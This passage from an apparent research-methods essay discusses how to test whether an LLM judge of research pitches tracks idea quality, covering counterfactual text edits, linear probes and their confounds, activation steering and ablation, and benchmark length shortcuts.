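All of the pitches, including those in the limited tier, came from published papers, so the models probably saw very few designs that couldn't answer the research question. A judge might have learned what separates a strong published idea from a limited one and still fail to mark down a broken design. Edits should therefore also change features that differ between tiers. An edited version of the pitch about family motivation, for instance, could predict that working hard for one's family improves relations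 at home instead of causing conflict, while keeping the theory, survey and length the same. If editors agreed that this was the less interesting idea, the judge should rate it lower.

### Reading a property from the activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers record the activations $h$ while the model reads many texts, label each text for some property, and fit a score such as

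$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where the weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations. If the score predicts the property in new texts, the property is *decodable*. A probe that predicted quality in new pitches would show that the activations contain information related to quality, but that information could come from a correlate.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem by comparing two scores. To apply the example to pitches, let $T$ be 1 for a strong idea and 0 for a weak one, and let $N$ be 1 for a fashionable topic and 0 for any other. One probe computes $T$ and the other computes $T + 0.5N$. The second gives strong ideas 1 or 1.5 and weak ideas 0 or 0.5. Both probes rank every strong idea above every weak one, so both look perfect, but changing only the topic from unfashionable to fashionable raises the second score by 0.5, half as much as changing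 a weak idea to a strong one.

Klein found the same problem in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one test, Klein trained probes to detect a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, using reviews in which opinions of food and service matched 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on versions of the reviews in which people had changed only the opinion of the food. In Qwen, these edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service, among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one. For Gemma, the range was 25% to 63%. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect.

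When food and service opinions were unrelated in the training data, the effect shrank, and in Klein's other tests the net effect mostly disappeared. Correlations in the training data could also mislead anyone probing a model that judges journal tiers. A "quality" probe trained on the tiers would pick up every link between topic and tier in the record, just as the model might have. The probe's success would therefore add little to what the model's accuracy already shows.

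Klein also tried choosing probes by their accuracy on texts where the two properties conflict. This reduced the unwanted response wherever it had been large and lowered accuracy slightly. Removing the correlated property from the activations first reduced the response further. But researchers have to specify that property in advance, so a probe that passes the check for topic could still be responding to genre.

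The edits had weaknesses here too. Two language models filtered most of them, and other model checks suggested that 12% to 22% of the accepted edits to negation had changed the opinion or otherwise damaged the text. Klein treats passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient to show that a probe measures the intended property.

### Changing the activations

A probe also can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. A judge's activations might contain a good estimate of an idea's quality while its verdict depends entirely on topic. To find out, researchers can intervene on the activations while the model reads a pitch. They can push them along the probe's direction,

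$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

or remove the part that lies along it,

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and let the model finish its computation. If adding $w$ raises the rating and a random push of the same size does not, the verdict depends on something in that direction.

The direction $w$ may still mix quality with topic, in which case pushing activations along it would also raise the rating given by a judge that uses only topic. An intervention shows that the judge uses a direction, and edits to the text help to show what the direction represents, so a study needs both. Klein edited the text but didn't intervene on the activations.

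Removing one property without disturbing others is also difficult. In research Klein cites, interventions that removed more of a property also disturbed the others more. If a judge's accuracy collapsed after researchers removed its "quality" direction, they would need to check that it could still recognise a pitch's topic and method.

### Applying both methods to journal tiers

The open Qwen3 models would suit such a study because researchers can read and change their activations. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on one field's pitches takes about an hour on a single A100, so researchers could train several copies and check that the results don't depend on one run. They should also test the model on the same edits before fine-tuning, because it may already recognise a broken design. Only an increase in the contrast after fine-tuning would suggest that the model had learned something from the journal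 record.

Editors who don't know which version is the original should compare the versions of each pitch before anyone sees the judge's ratings. For topic edits, they should also say whether the new topic would change their own decision. The study should report how many edits of each kind the editors rejected.

The edits must not introduce a shortcut of their own. Chen and colleagues examined RewardBench, a benchmark whose designers had tried to remove the advantage of longer answers. On the released data, always choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. Similarly, if broken pitches tended to be shorter than paraphrases, a model that scored short texts lower would pass the edit test on length alone. A simple model trained to tell the two kinds of edit apart by length and style would detect such a shortcut.

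A probe study should start with a set of pitches in which tier is unrelated to topic, and use editors' comparisons as well as journal labels. The probe's score should fall when an edit damages the idea and stay nearly the same when only the wording or an irrelevant topic changes. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction is worth doing only if the probe passes these tests, and the effect should be compared with that of pushing along random directions.

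Smaller effects take more pitches to detect. If a judge lowered its verdict after 30% of the damaging edits and 10% of the paraphrases, about 60 pitches, each edited both ways, would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 15% and 10%, it would take roughly 700.
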